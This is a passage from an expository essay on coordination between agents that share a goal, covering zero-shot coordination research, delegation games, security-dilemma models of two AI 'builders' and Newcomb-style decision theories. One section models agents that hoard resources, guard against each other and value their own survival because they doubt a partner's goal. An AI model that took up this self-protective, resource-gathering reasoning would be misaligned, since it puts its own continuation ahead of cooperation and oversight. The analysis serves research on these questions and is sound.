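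If H goes left and A goes right, H now expects A to go right with probability ⅔, while A expects H to go left with probability ⅔. Both switch, and they miss each other again. Their counts are then even, so they choose at random once more. A pair that hasn't yet met therefore has an even chance of meeting in each odd-numbered round, and after seven rounds one pair in 16 still hasn't met.

H can't learn this way in the valley if H keeps both agents in camp, because H never sees which path A would take. Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on what H means by "0.5". If H thinks A always takes the same path but doesn't know which, entering once is worth 4 on average. The next day they will get 10 by entering again if A took the high path, and 5 by staying in camp if it didn't, which averages 7.5. Over two days the trial is worth 11.5, compared with 10 for staying in camp. If H thinks A tosses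 a coin every day, H can't learn anything about the next visit from the first and should stay in camp.

Agents that practise with only one partner can learn habits that are useless with anyone else. In a constructed example, Garrido-Merchán considers pairs that score 1 for sending the same symbol and 0 for sending different ones. One pair learns always to send 0 and another always to send 1. Both pairs' policies are optimal, but an agent from one pair scores 0 when working with an agent from the other. The average training score does not reveal this, so he recommends measuring cross-play, the score when agents from separate training runs work together.

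Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed an early method for avoiding the problem, Other-Play, in 2020. They illustrate it with a game in which two players score only if they pull the same one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Partners who train together learn to pull one of the nine, but agents trained separately have a one in nine chance of having learned the same one, so they average 0.11 when paired. Other-Play shuffles the interchangeable parts of the game for each agent during training. An agent then cannot rely on "the third lever", because that may be a different lever for its partner. It learns to pull the 0.9 lever, the only one both can identify, and scores 0.9 with any partner trained in the same way.

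Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to exchange hints. Agents trained with a standard method scored about 24 out of 25 with their own training partners and less than 3 with partners from other training runs. With Other-Play and an additional training task, the score with unfamiliar partners rose to about 22. But someone has to specify which parts of a game are interchangeable, which is harder for a kitchen than for a row of levers.

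A common alternative is to train an agent with many different partners, in the hope that it will meet most of the conventions it needs. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) argues that this approach is often specific to one task and adapts poorly to partners unlike those in training. Its test uses a cooperative cooking game and holds some partners out of training. It tests new partners separately from new kitchen layouts, so that trouble adapting to a new partner isn't confused with trouble handling an unfamiliar kitchen. Chance events and limited views make it harder for partners to succeed through a memorised routine.

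More recent methods try to give agents that have not trained together something in common. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) train agents to direct their visual attention to the same conspicuous objects while they work, since any partner can see these objects without having learned a private code in training. They report consistently better coordination with unknown partners, and argue that the method complements the removal of arbitrary conventions and outperforms that approach used alone. The idea resembles what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a choice that stands out to both sides without any agreement.

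*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for predicting the behaviour of a partner that the agent often can't see. During training, the agent uses both agents' observations to learn a description of the partner that it can later infer from its own observations alone. A second component uses the history of play to estimate where the hidden partner is and how it tends to behave. The method had the highest average performance of those compared on three benchmarks, and the researchers also tested it with people on one of them. Comparing the methods with each other doesn't establish how close the best one comes to the performance of a pair that has practised together.

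### Wanting the same thing and being good at it together

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, by Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, separates agents' preferences from their ability to act on them. It studies games in which several people each leave their choices to a machine. In one example, two driverless cars can each take a fast road worth 6 or a coastal road worth 2. Congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take the fast road, and by 2 if both take the coastal road. The only equilibrium is for both to take the fast road and get 3 each. Splitting up would raise the average to 4, but the car on the coastal road would get 2 and could get 3 by switching. The loss comes from a conflict between the cars' preferences. H and A have no such conflict in the valley, so any loss there comes from how they choose.

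Sourbut and colleagues measure each source of loss separately. Collective alignment is 1 when all the agents have the same preferences. Collective capability compares what the agents achieve with the best and worst they might expect. For agents that each choose rationally, it is 0 if they do as well as the worst equilibrium and 1 if they do as well as the best joint policy. In the valley, two agents have a capability of about 0.03 if both take the low path and 1 if both take the high path. Their alignment is 1 in both cases. The researchers chose the worst equilibrium as the baseline so that the measure would capture losses like this among agents with common interests.

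They prove that any one of the measures can take any value while the others stay fixed. They also show that nearly identical preferences do not guarantee a good result, even when there is only one equilibrium. The Traveller's Dilemma is an example. Two travellers each claim any whole number from 2 to 100 for a lost suitcase. Both receive the lower claim, except that whoever claimed less gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. From any pair of equal claims above 2, either traveller can gain by claiming 1 less, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. Even if the upper limit rises to a million, their payoffs differ by at most 4 in any outcome, but they still get only 2 each in equilibrium.

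When two agents have exactly the same payoffs, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, so if there is only one equilibrium, it is the best policy. The agents can end up badly off only because there are several equilibria or because they fail to reach one.

Sourbut and colleagues tested how much each measure matters by generating small random games with about ten outcomes each and changing one measure while holding the others at 0.9. Alignment affected people's average payoff more than capability did. They attribute this to the ease of coordinating in such small games, so the result may not apply to larger ones. They also found alignment much easier to estimate from data. Someone who knows the payoffs can compare them directly, but judging capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved, and an observer who only sees H and A in camp has no record of that.

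### Talk, conventions and planners

The simplest remedy is for A to tell H that it will take the high path. A has no motive to mislead H, since both lose from a mismatch. The message doesn't have to be very reliable. Suppose H thinks A would certainly say "high" if it planned to take the high path, and would say "high" with probability r if it planned to take the low one. Hearing "high" then raises H's estimate of the probability that A will take the high path from 0.5 to 1/(1 + r), which is enough for H to enter as long as r is below 5/7.

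But the message works only if H takes it to mean something. Garrido-Merchán points out that even with a common payoff, free communication has an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message, so the speaker has no reason to make them informative. A shared language solves this problem, but agents that have to invent one face another game with several equilibria.

A convention, such as Boutilier's example of driving on the right, can replace communication. In the penalty game, the convention "H plays a and A plays c" is enough to secure 10, although the reverse would be just as good. A coin that both agents can see also works if they agree in advance that heads means one pair of actions and tails the other. Conventions also save effort, because agents that trust them can stop updating their forecasts. Boutilier sees this as a practical advantage when actions sometimes fail, because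 a run of bad luck can otherwise lead well-coordinated agents to change their actions.

A central planner makes the agents' choices for them. It values entering the valley at 10 because it will send both agents along the high path. Boutilier shows that separate agents can use the same values in a longer problem by calculating what each state would be worth if they coordinated from then on, and treating those values as the payoffs of a small game at the current step. If they coordinate in every such game, they carry out an optimal joint policy. An agent that doubts it can coordinate in the valley should not use the planner's 10 when deciding whether to enter, because the valley is worth only 12q − 2 to that agent.

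The value of these remedies depends on the penalty for a mismatch. Garrido-Merchán describes two rescuers looking for a victim behind one of two doors. Each gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both choose the right door and −10 if both choose the wrong one. If they lose 20 points for choosing different doors, their best plan without comparing signals is to agree beforehand on one door and ignore the signals, for an average score of 0. If they lose only 2, both should follow their signals, for an average of 5.36. If they could compare signals and had a rule for what to do when the signals conflict, they would average 6 in either case. Comparing signals therefore adds 6 points on average when the penalty is 20, but only 0.64 when it is 2.

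## Two builders who do not know that they share a goal

In the foggy valley, both agents knew they would always receive the same payoff. A reader of the 2022 gridworld experiments asked Harris what happens without that knowledge. Suppose two agents want exactly the same house, but neither understands what goes on inside the other. Each reasons that if it dies, the other may build the wrong house or none at all. So each gathers resources to protect itself and ends up fighting the other for them.

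Harris replied that his model is of little help here because its order of training removes the uncertainty. H never has to infer A's goal, and A knows H's finished policy. The experiments therefore neither support nor refute the reader's story, but a small model can show when it would happen.

### When guarding is the better plan

Each builder can trust the other and put all its time and bricks into the house, or guard and spend some of them on fences and a private store. If both want the same house, they always receive the same payoff. If A wants something else, it takes whatever H leaves unprotected. H's payoffs are:

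| | A shares the goal and trusts | A shares the goal and guards | A has another goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| H trusts | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| H guards | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Let p be the probability H assigns to A sharing the goal. If H expects a like-minded A to trust, trusting is worth 10p and guarding is worth 6p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + p, so trusting is better if p is above 5/9, or about 0.56. If H expects a like-minded A to guard, trusting is worth 6p and guarding is worth 5, so trusting is better if p is above 5/6, or about 0.83.

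Between these two values, H's best choice depends on what it expects a like-minded A to do. At p = 0.7, if a like-minded A would trust, trusting is worth 7 to H and guarding 5.7. If a like-minded A would guard, trusting is worth 4.2 and guarding 5. When p is 0.7 for both builders, mutual trust and mutual guarding are therefore both stable, because neither builder gains by switching alone. Mutual trust gives them 10 and mutual guarding 5, although their goals are identical in both cases.

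The builders can also value the same means differently. Suppose H is at 0.7 and A at 0.9, and each expects the other to guard. H would give as much as 0.8 for a lock that makes guarding possible. A would give nothing for the lock, because trusting is worth 5.4 to A and guarding only 5.

Similar reasoning applies to the reader's point about survival. Suppose either builder could finish the house alone, and the finished house is worth 10. If H dies, the house will still get finished if A shares the goal, but not if A doesn't. H's survival is therefore worth 10(1 − p) to H's goal, which is 3 at p = 0.7 and nothing at p = 1. With the drill, H's survival mattered only if H could do something that A couldn't. Here it may matter even if A is just as skilled, because H can't be sure that A wants the house.

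A builder who takes precautions can then make the other less willing to cooperate. Suppose A thinks there is a 0.7 probability that H is like-minded. A also thinks a like-minded builder would put up a fence before work starts with probability 0.5, and that a hostile one always would. If H puts up a fence as a sensible precaution, A's estimate falls to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.30), or about 0.54. A now guards even if it expects a like-minded H to trust.

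### Knowing what the other knows

Suppose H is certain that A shares its goal, but A thinks there is only a 0.5 chance that H does, so A guards. H still trusts, because that gets them both 6, while guarding would get them both 5. H's certainty gains them one point over mutual guarding, but because of A's doubt they get four points less than if both had trusted.

A may also guard because it is wrong about H's beliefs. Suppose A's estimate is 0.7, while H remains certain and will trust. A should trust if it thinks a like-minded H would do so with a probability above about 0.38. But if A wrongly believes that H has serious doubts about A, it expects H to guard, and so guards too. A could correct this mistake by learning that H is sure of A's goal, without learning anything new about H's goal.

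In this model, two builders who each know that the other shares the goal will both trust, since trusting is then better whatever the other does. Neither needs to know what the other knows. That changes if one builder guarding alone is worse than both guarding. Suppose a lone guard locks up the only tools on the site, so the payoff is 4 instead of 6, while two guards each keep their own tools and still get 5. H should now guard if it expects A to guard, even if it is certain of A's goal.

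Suppose both builders know that they share the goal, but H thinks there is a 10% chance that A knows it. H expects A to trust if A knows and guard if A doesn't. Trusting is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to H, and guarding is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.9, so H guards. If A knows that H reasons this way, A guards too. Both get 5, and telling each builder privately that the other shares its goal wouldn't help, because they already know.

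An announcement that both builders hear together would help, because it makes their shared goal common knowledge. Both could still guard after that, but only if each expects the other to guard solely because the other expects the same of it. This is the forecasting problem from the valley, without any doubt about goals.

Guarino and Ziegler (2025), in *Capturing Misalignment*, study agents who are wrong about each other's beliefs. In their example, Ann is certain that it will rain in Paris tomorrow and that Bob agrees, while Bob is certain that it won't and that Ann agrees. Similarly, if H is sure that the goal is shared, A is sure that it isn't, and each thinks the other agrees, then H trusts and expects 10, while A guards and expects 5. Both get 6 and are surprised. Guarino and Ziegler show that the standard way of modelling beliefs about beliefs cannot properly represent such a pair.

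### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the builders' problem the security dilemma. A state that arms only to defend itself makes its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too, and all end up worse off. Robert Jervis, who gave the classic accounts in 1976 and 1978, compared this to a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best to cooperate if the other does and to play safe otherwise. According to *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), Jervis thought irrationality drove the spiral. Baliga and Sjöström agree that it is hard to see why rational players would arm if everyone knew the game was a stag hunt, and look for the cause in doubts about the other side's preferences.

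Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, give a simple version of this theory. Each player is either normal, with stag-hunt preferences, or bad, and a bad player always attacks. Two normal players get 1 each from peace and 0 each from conflict. A normal player who attacks a peaceful one gets g, which is less than 1, and a normal player who stays peaceful while the other attacks loses l. If µ is the probability that the other player is bad, peace can be an equilibrium only if

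µ ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l)

for both players. The builders' numbers can be put on this scale by subtracting 5 and dividing by 5. Guarding beside a builder who trusts is then worth 0.2, and trusting beside a hostile one loses 1. The formula gives µ ≤ 0.44, which is the same condition as p ≥ 0.56.

The two models differ in how much a player loses when a like-minded partner guards. In the security dilemma, a peaceful player loses l whether the attacker is bad or frightened, so conflict remains an equilibrium even if each player is certain that the other is normal. When builders share a goal, a frightened partner wastes bricks but doesn't steal them, so the payoff falls to 6 rather than 0, which is why guarding stops making sense above 0.83.

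For the same reason, one-sided trust has different results in the two cases. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that even a player known by everyone to be normal faces conflict if she mistrusts the other player enough. She attacks out of fear, and the other player attacks too because he expects this. In the builders' first table, a builder who is certain of its partner's goal keeps trusting and accepts the 6. The dilemma can therefore persist among agents with a common payoff while they doubt that it is common, but once they are certain, it persists only in cases like the locked tools.

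#### How a little doubt can spread

If there are only two types of player and the bad type is rare, normal players have no reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström show that this result can fail when players differ by degrees. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) presents a version that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose each player's private cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A player gains 0.1 by arming against an unarmed player and loses 1.1 by facing an armed player unarmed.

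A tenth of players have costs below 0.1 and arm whatever the other player does. Players with costs up to 0.2 then arm because they fear meeting one of them. This raises the chance of meeting an armed player to 20%, so players with costs up to 0.3 arm, and so on until everyone is armed. If the loss were only 0.6, the spiral would stop with 20% of players armed.

These players don't have common payoffs, since even a player that arms itself wants the other to stay unarmed. But a similar spiral can occur among builders who all want the same house and differ only in how sure they are of each other. Suppose their estimates p are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.8, and each builder knows the spread but not its partner's estimate. About 19% have estimates below 0.56, so they guard. A builder who takes this into account needs an estimate of at least 0.59 to trust. About 31% now guard, which raises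 the requirement to 0.62, and so on until nobody trusts.

The outcome depends on how confident the most confident builders are. If the estimates run from 0.5 to 0.9 instead, some builders trust no matter what the others do, and the spiral stops with about 28% of builders guarding.

### Talking

If a hostile A would gain from being trusted, H should not change its estimate of p when A says that it wants the same house, because a hostile A would say so too. Talk can still help if p is already above 0.56. At p = 0.7, H's remaining worry is that a like-minded A might guard. If H believes that a like-minded A says "I will trust you" when it means to trust, H can trust as well and expect 7, although it still thinks there is a 30% chance that A is lying about its goal.

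Baliga and Sjöström prove that talk can do more in their arms race, reducing the probability of a race from 1 to almost 0. Each player first says "Hawk" or "Dove". Peaceable players say "Dove", and so do the toughest, who hope to catch the others unarmed. Players in between say "Hawk", because they most want to know what the other will do. If both say "Hawk", neither arms, since the players who always arm never say it. If the messages differ, both arm. If both say "Dove", peaceable players risk staying unarmed. Fear cannot spread to them from the toughest players, because the players in between have all said "Hawk".

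This works only if the players who always arm are rare enough. These players imitate peaceable ones. A historical parallel is the 1935 naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one. Baliga and Sjöström describe Hitler as signing treaties that he did not intend to respect.

### Signals that a hostile agent would not send

Actions can be more convincing than words if a hostile agent would lose a lot by taking them. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) argues that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players will.

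Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested his theory in a laboratory with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. Pairs played two rounds, and the payoffs in the second were:

| | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1 | $0.67 |
| Player defects alone | $0.67 | $1 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Player cooperates alone | $0 | $0 |

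The first round had the same payoffs multiplied by a factor α, which ranged from 0.2 to 2. Each player knew their own type but only the probability of each type the other player might be.

Suppose one player in three is benign, and only benign players cooperate in the first round. A hostile player who imitates them gives up about 33α cents in that round, where α measures how much the round matters, and gains 22 cents in the second by exploiting a partner it has fooled. It therefore loses overall by imitating them if α is above ⅔. A benign player who cooperates gives up about 11α cents in the first round and also gains 22 cents in the second, so it gains overall if α is below 2. When α is between ⅔ and 2, cooperation in the first round therefore reveals who is benign.

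The results followed this pattern, but the effects were much weaker than Kydd's theory predicts. Benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Even at those stakes, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate when only a third of players were benign. Cooperation was more common when players were more likely to meet a benign partner, whereas according to the theory, the right stakes can overcome any initial level of mistrust.

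The benign players in this experiment didn't share a goal in the strict sense, since one who cooperated alone got nothing while the partner got $0.67. With a common payoff, a player gives up less to send a signal. If A signals by handing H a load of bricks and H shares A's goal, the bricks go into the same house and A loses nothing. If H is hostile, A loses the bricks' full worth, X.

Suppose A thinks there is a 0.7 chance that H shares its goal, and that both builders would otherwise guard and get 5. If a gift of bricks worth X would convince a like-minded H, A can trust H and expect 7, minus 0.3X for the risk of losing the bricks. The gift is therefore worthwhile for A if X is below about 6.7. If A were hostile, it would lose X whoever received the bricks. If a hostile A would gain at most 4 from being trusted, any gift worth between 4 and 6.7 proves that A shares the goal. If it would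 gain more than 6.7, no gift can both prove this and be worthwhile.

Taking turns can also help. Suppose H goes first, and a hostile builder would never openly trust. If a like-minded A sees H trust, it knows that H shares its goal and trusts in return. H can then expect 10p from trusting, compared with 5 if both guard, so it should trust whenever p is above 0.5. If A mistakes H's trust for guarding one time in five, the threshold rises only to about 0.54. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model too, when mistrust is moderate and mistakes are rare, moving in turn removes the equilibrium in which everyone fights. Taking turns helps only if H can commit its bricks where A can see them and A cannot explain the move as a trick.

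### Inspection and disclosure

Inspection can show what a builder has, but not always what it wants. Baliga and Sjöström make a similar distinction in a game about the spread of weapons, between hard information, which others can verify, and a leader's type, which they can't. If H finds a private hoard in A's store, the hoard is strong evidence that A has a different goal only if builders who share H's goal seldom keep one. When fear makes nearly everyone hoard, H learns little from an inspection. Inspecting can even do harm, as H's fence did when it lowered A's estimate from 0.7 to 0.54.

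It also matters who sees the result. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study a repeated game in which one player sometimes mistakes the other's peaceful move for an attack. Two normal players eventually learn to trust each other and stay at peace if both can see that the mistake has happened. If only one sees the mistaken signal, they can fall into permanent conflict, because the other doesn't know what needs explaining. Two builders would therefore do better to read an inspector's report together than to receive separate copies in private.

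An AI system might be able to disclose its goal directly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, from a series by Jesse Clifton and colleagues, explains that private information leads to conflict between highly capable AI systems only if they have some reason or need to keep it private. They may be unable to prove what they want, or they may gain by hiding it. Two agents with a common payoff have no motive to mislead each other, but an agent that isn't sure its partner shares the goal may hesitate to reveal plans that an enemy could exploit.

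One response is for each agent to reveal its information only if the other does the same. In Di Giovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, the agents are computer programs that can inspect each other. Earlier research had shown that such programs can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma by making commitments that depend on each other's commitments, but it had not accounted for private information.

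Disclosure also affects agents that can't provide proof. Suppose H's estimate is 0.7, and 80% of like-minded agents can prove their goal while no hostile agent can fake the proof. An A that offers proof raises H's estimate to 1. An A that offers none lowers it to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.30), or about 0.32, so H guards against it. The 20% of like-minded agents that can't prove their goal are therefore worse off than if no agent could prove its goal.

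A copy of A's program is also useful to H as proof only if H can understand it and check that it is the program A is running. Even then, H learns only about A. A may still have reason to guard unless it both knows that H has checked and has equally good evidence about H.

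## Same goal and same information, different decision rules

H and A now raise money for the same charity. They agree on every fact, know that they share the goal, and forecast each other's behaviour correctly. The remaining condition for equal values is that both agents turn beliefs into values in the same way. They can fail to meet it because one makes mistakes in choosing, or because they have different attitudes to risk. They can also fail to meet it when both calculate perfectly and want the highest expected sum for the charity, because they may disagree about which probabilities to use.

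### Two ways to value the same choice

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced philosophers to a puzzle in which the two calculations give different answers. An agent faces a clear box containing 1,000 and an opaque box containing either 1,000,000 or nothing. It can take the opaque box alone or both boxes, and whatever it takes goes to the charity. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put 1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, left it empty otherwise, and then went away.

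A follows evidential decision theory. It values an act by what it would expect if it learned that it had performed the act:

value of an act = Σ P(outcome | I do the act) × value of the outcome

If A takes one box, that is strong evidence that the predictor expected this and filled the opaque box. A's two options are therefore worth

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

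and A takes one box.

H follows causal decision theory. Gibbard and Harper put this theory into a now standard form in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), evaluating each act by what would happen if the agent performed it. H's choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. If H gives probability p to that box being full, taking it alone is worth 1,000,000p and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 more whatever p is, so H takes both.

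H agrees with A that agents who take one box receive 990,000 on average and agents who take both receive 11,000. It would even be glad to learn that it was about to take one box, but it doesn't count that as a reason to take one box. The disagreement doesn't require a nearly perfect predictor, since A takes one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Nozick observed that almost everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people split about evenly on what it is. According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

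### The value of a binding device

Suppose each agent has its own pair of boxes and, before the prediction, can buy a device that will force it to take only the opaque box. H knows that without the device it will take both boxes, that the predictor will probably foresee this, and that it can expect 11,000. With the device it can expect 990,000, so H would pay up to 979,000 for the device. A will take only the opaque box anyway, so it would pay nothing.

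Causal decision theory supports buying the device before the predictor acts, because the purchase causes her to expect H to take only one box, and so to fill that box. Once she has left, the device can only prevent H from taking the extra 1,000, so H would pay up to 1,000 to avoid it. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, adds that binding doesn't help a causal decision theorist if the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born.

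H and A therefore value having the same device differently. But A also knows that H will take both boxes if nothing stops it, so A agrees that the charity should spend up to 979,000 on a device for H. They agree that A doesn't need one, just as only the swimmer needed the boat.

The agents disagree about a single purchase if it comes after the prediction. Suppose H's clear box is locked, and a locksmith offers the charity a key. With the key H will take both boxes, and without it H can take only the opaque one. In either case, the predictor's forecast of what H would end up taking is 99% reliable. Before the decision, H and A both think the charity is equally likely to buy the key or not, so both give the opaque box a 50% chance of being full.

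| | Value to H | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the key | 501,000 | 11,000 |
| Leave it | 500,000 | 990,000 |

H would pay up to 1,000 for the key. A wants the charity to refuse it even as a gift, and would give up as much as 979,000 to keep it from H. H and A have the same goal, the same probabilities and the same expectations of what H will do with the key. H uses the overall 50% chance that the box is full whether or not the charity buys the key, while A uses 1% if the charity buys it and 99% if it doesn't.

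In other situations, A would pay and H would not. Suppose A is about to see inside its opaque box before choosing. If the box is full, A will prefer 1,001,000 to 1,000,000, and if it is empty, A will prefer 1,000 to nothing. A will therefore take both boxes whatever it sees, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. So A would pay up to 979,000 for a blindfold. H takes both boxes with or without a blindfold, so it would pay nothing for one. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, find it alarming that evidential theorists can expect to lose by learning more.

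### Why the disagreement vanishes in a Markov decision process

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) doesn't depend on the rule or reasoning that led the agent to choose a. To value an action a, A uses the probability of s′ given that it takes a, while H uses the probability that s′ would follow if it took a. Here, both equal P(s′ | s, a).

If the process has a last step, the two agents therefore assign the same value to every option at that step and to every state in which they might face it. They can then use those values to calculate the values at the step before, and so on back to the start. If the process never ends, both agents solve the same set of equations, which under the usual conditions has only one solution. In both cases, H and A have identical tables of V and Q, so each means has the same value to H as to A.

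Newcomb's problem doesn't fit this model because the chance of a full box depends on what the agent does later. It becomes an ordinary decision process if the agent chooses first and someone who has watched the choice then decides whether to fill the box, making a mistake 1% of the time. In this version, H's choice affects the contents, so H also values one box at 990,000 and both boxes at 11,000, takes one box, and has no use for the device. If a coin toss decides whether to fill the box, both agents take both boxes, which are worth 501,000 compared with 500,000 for one.

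Yudkowsky and Soares say the two theories agree when an agent's act correlates only with events that the act causes.

On the 2022 grid, A responded to H's whole policy, but H had learned that policy alongside an agent that moved randomly, so H never had to consider such a response when choosing. The proof that identical rewards give identical values also still holds, because it compares the agents' rewards under a joint policy that is already given. If H has no device, any observer who knows this expects 11,000 from H's boxes, under either causal or evidential decision theory.

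### Does the price count against H?

H would pay 979,000 to stop itself from making the choice its theory recommends, which Yudkowsky and Soares regard as a serious defect. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to act predictably as though bound. They also expect a correct theory of choice to recommend its own use, whereas causal decision theory recommends that agents stop following it in future problems of this kind. Some causal decision theorists accept that consequence and hold that a rational agent's plans can change in this way.

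A simpler objection is that agents like A end up with more money. Gibbard and Harper imagine someone asking the causal theorist, "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" According to Meacham, they answer that a good predictor who rewards irrational behaviour will make irrational people rich. H could have found the opaque box full only if the predictor had erred, and taking one box at that point would only have lost the charity 1,000.

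Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, gives an argument that supports H. If a friend has the same goals and started with the same beliefs as you, but has since learned more, then surely you should follow their advice, even if they can't tell you what they learned. In Newcomb's problem, a friend who had looked inside the opaque box would advise you to take both boxes, whether it was full or empty. A knows this in advance and still takes only the opaque box.

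Meacham finds the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality unsatisfying. It shows that causal theorists can hold their view consistently, but it gives evidential theorists no reason to change theirs, since they deny that taking one box is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the claim because Newcomb's predictor pays any agent she expects to take one box, however it reaches that decision, whereas a predictor who paid only agents that chose options in alphabetical order would be rewarding a particular method of reasoning.

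Wolfgang Schwarz compares the argument from wealth to saying that you should fly First Class because people who fly First Class are rich. The comparison shows that the statistic alone doesn't justify the choice, but it doesn't refute A. A learns something about what is in the opaque box by choosing, whereas someone who already knows their bank balance learns nothing about it by choosing a ticket.

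Causal theorists can also point to cases where evidential theorists end up poorer. Arntzenius describes repeated bets on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, 90% of which the Yankees win. A bet on the Yankees gains 1 or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains 2 or loses 1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor announces whether the agent will win it. A always backs the Red Sox, because it would rather win 2 than 1 if it hears "you will win", and lose 1 than 2 if it hears "you will lose". It loses 0.70 per game on average. H ignores the announcement, backs the Yankees and gains 0.70 per game on average. Before a series of ten games, A would pay up to 14 for a device that made it always bet on the Yankees, and H would pay nothing for it.

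A could avoid this loss by binding itself before the announcements, just as H could avoid its loss in Newcomb's problem by binding itself before the prediction. Meacham examines the view that a theory is not at fault for bad results that affect only agents who can't bind themselves. He calls this the Binding Principle and traces it to a paper by Arntzenius and two colleagues. The principle would excuse A in the baseball case but would not fully excuse H, because if the predictor acted before H was born, even an H that could bind itself would end up with 11,000.

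Meacham rejects the principle. He argues that saying H would have done well with a device amounts to saying it would have done well in a different situation. An agent without a device still needs to know what to do, and other rules avoid the loss. Under one of them, which he calls cohesive decision theory, an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do, judged by its initial beliefs. One odd consequence is that an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar should go there even if she expects to start drinking once she arrives, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

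### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third rule, functional decision theory. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent computes the same function as the agent. The agent therefore expects the prediction to match its choice, takes one box, and does not need a device.

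The rule differs from A's when a correlation has another source. In one example, a lesion makes people want to smoke and usually also gives them a fatal cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. A standard evidential theorist gives up smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion, although giving it up can't prevent the cancer. A functional theorist smokes, since the lesion contains no model of the theorist's decision. H would smoke too, and would refuse a device that committed it to not smoking.

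The three rules also come apart if both of Newcomb's boxes are clear and the predictor fills the second one only if she expects the agent to leave the 1,000 behind on seeing both full. Here is the most that each kind of agent would pay for a device that bound it to take one box:

| When the agent can buy the device | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction, one box opaque | 979,000 | 0 | 0 |
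| Before the prediction, both boxes clear | 979,000 | 979,000 | 0 |

When both boxes are transparent, the functional theorist leaves the 1,000 behind even when it can see the 1,000,000 in the other box. Arntzenius calls this choice insane. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents willing to take both boxes will usually find the 1,000,000 box empty. They compare the case to one in which a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if she predicts that he will pay her 1,000 once they reach the city. Many people think he should pay, even though he is already safe by then.

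Yudkowsky and Soares's theory requires an agent to consider what would happen if a function gave a different output. The function's actual output is mathematically necessary, so this is like considering what would follow if a correct sum had a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares have no satisfactory general account of how to reason about this, and they consider it the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory.

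The choice of rule can also matter when an agent faces a partner with the same goal instead of a predictor. In the foggy valley, staying in camp is worth 5 to both agents, both taking the high path 10, both taking the low path 0, and splitting up −2. Suppose H and A are exact copies and know it. If they are causal theorists who each expect the other to go low, they stay in the bad equilibrium, where neither wants the key to the gate. If they are functional theorists, each reasons that both will make the same decision, so the valley is worth 10 and the key is worth up to 5. A functional theorist that is less sure its partner is a copy, and expects any other partner to go low, should still enter if it puts the chance of a copy above 7/12.
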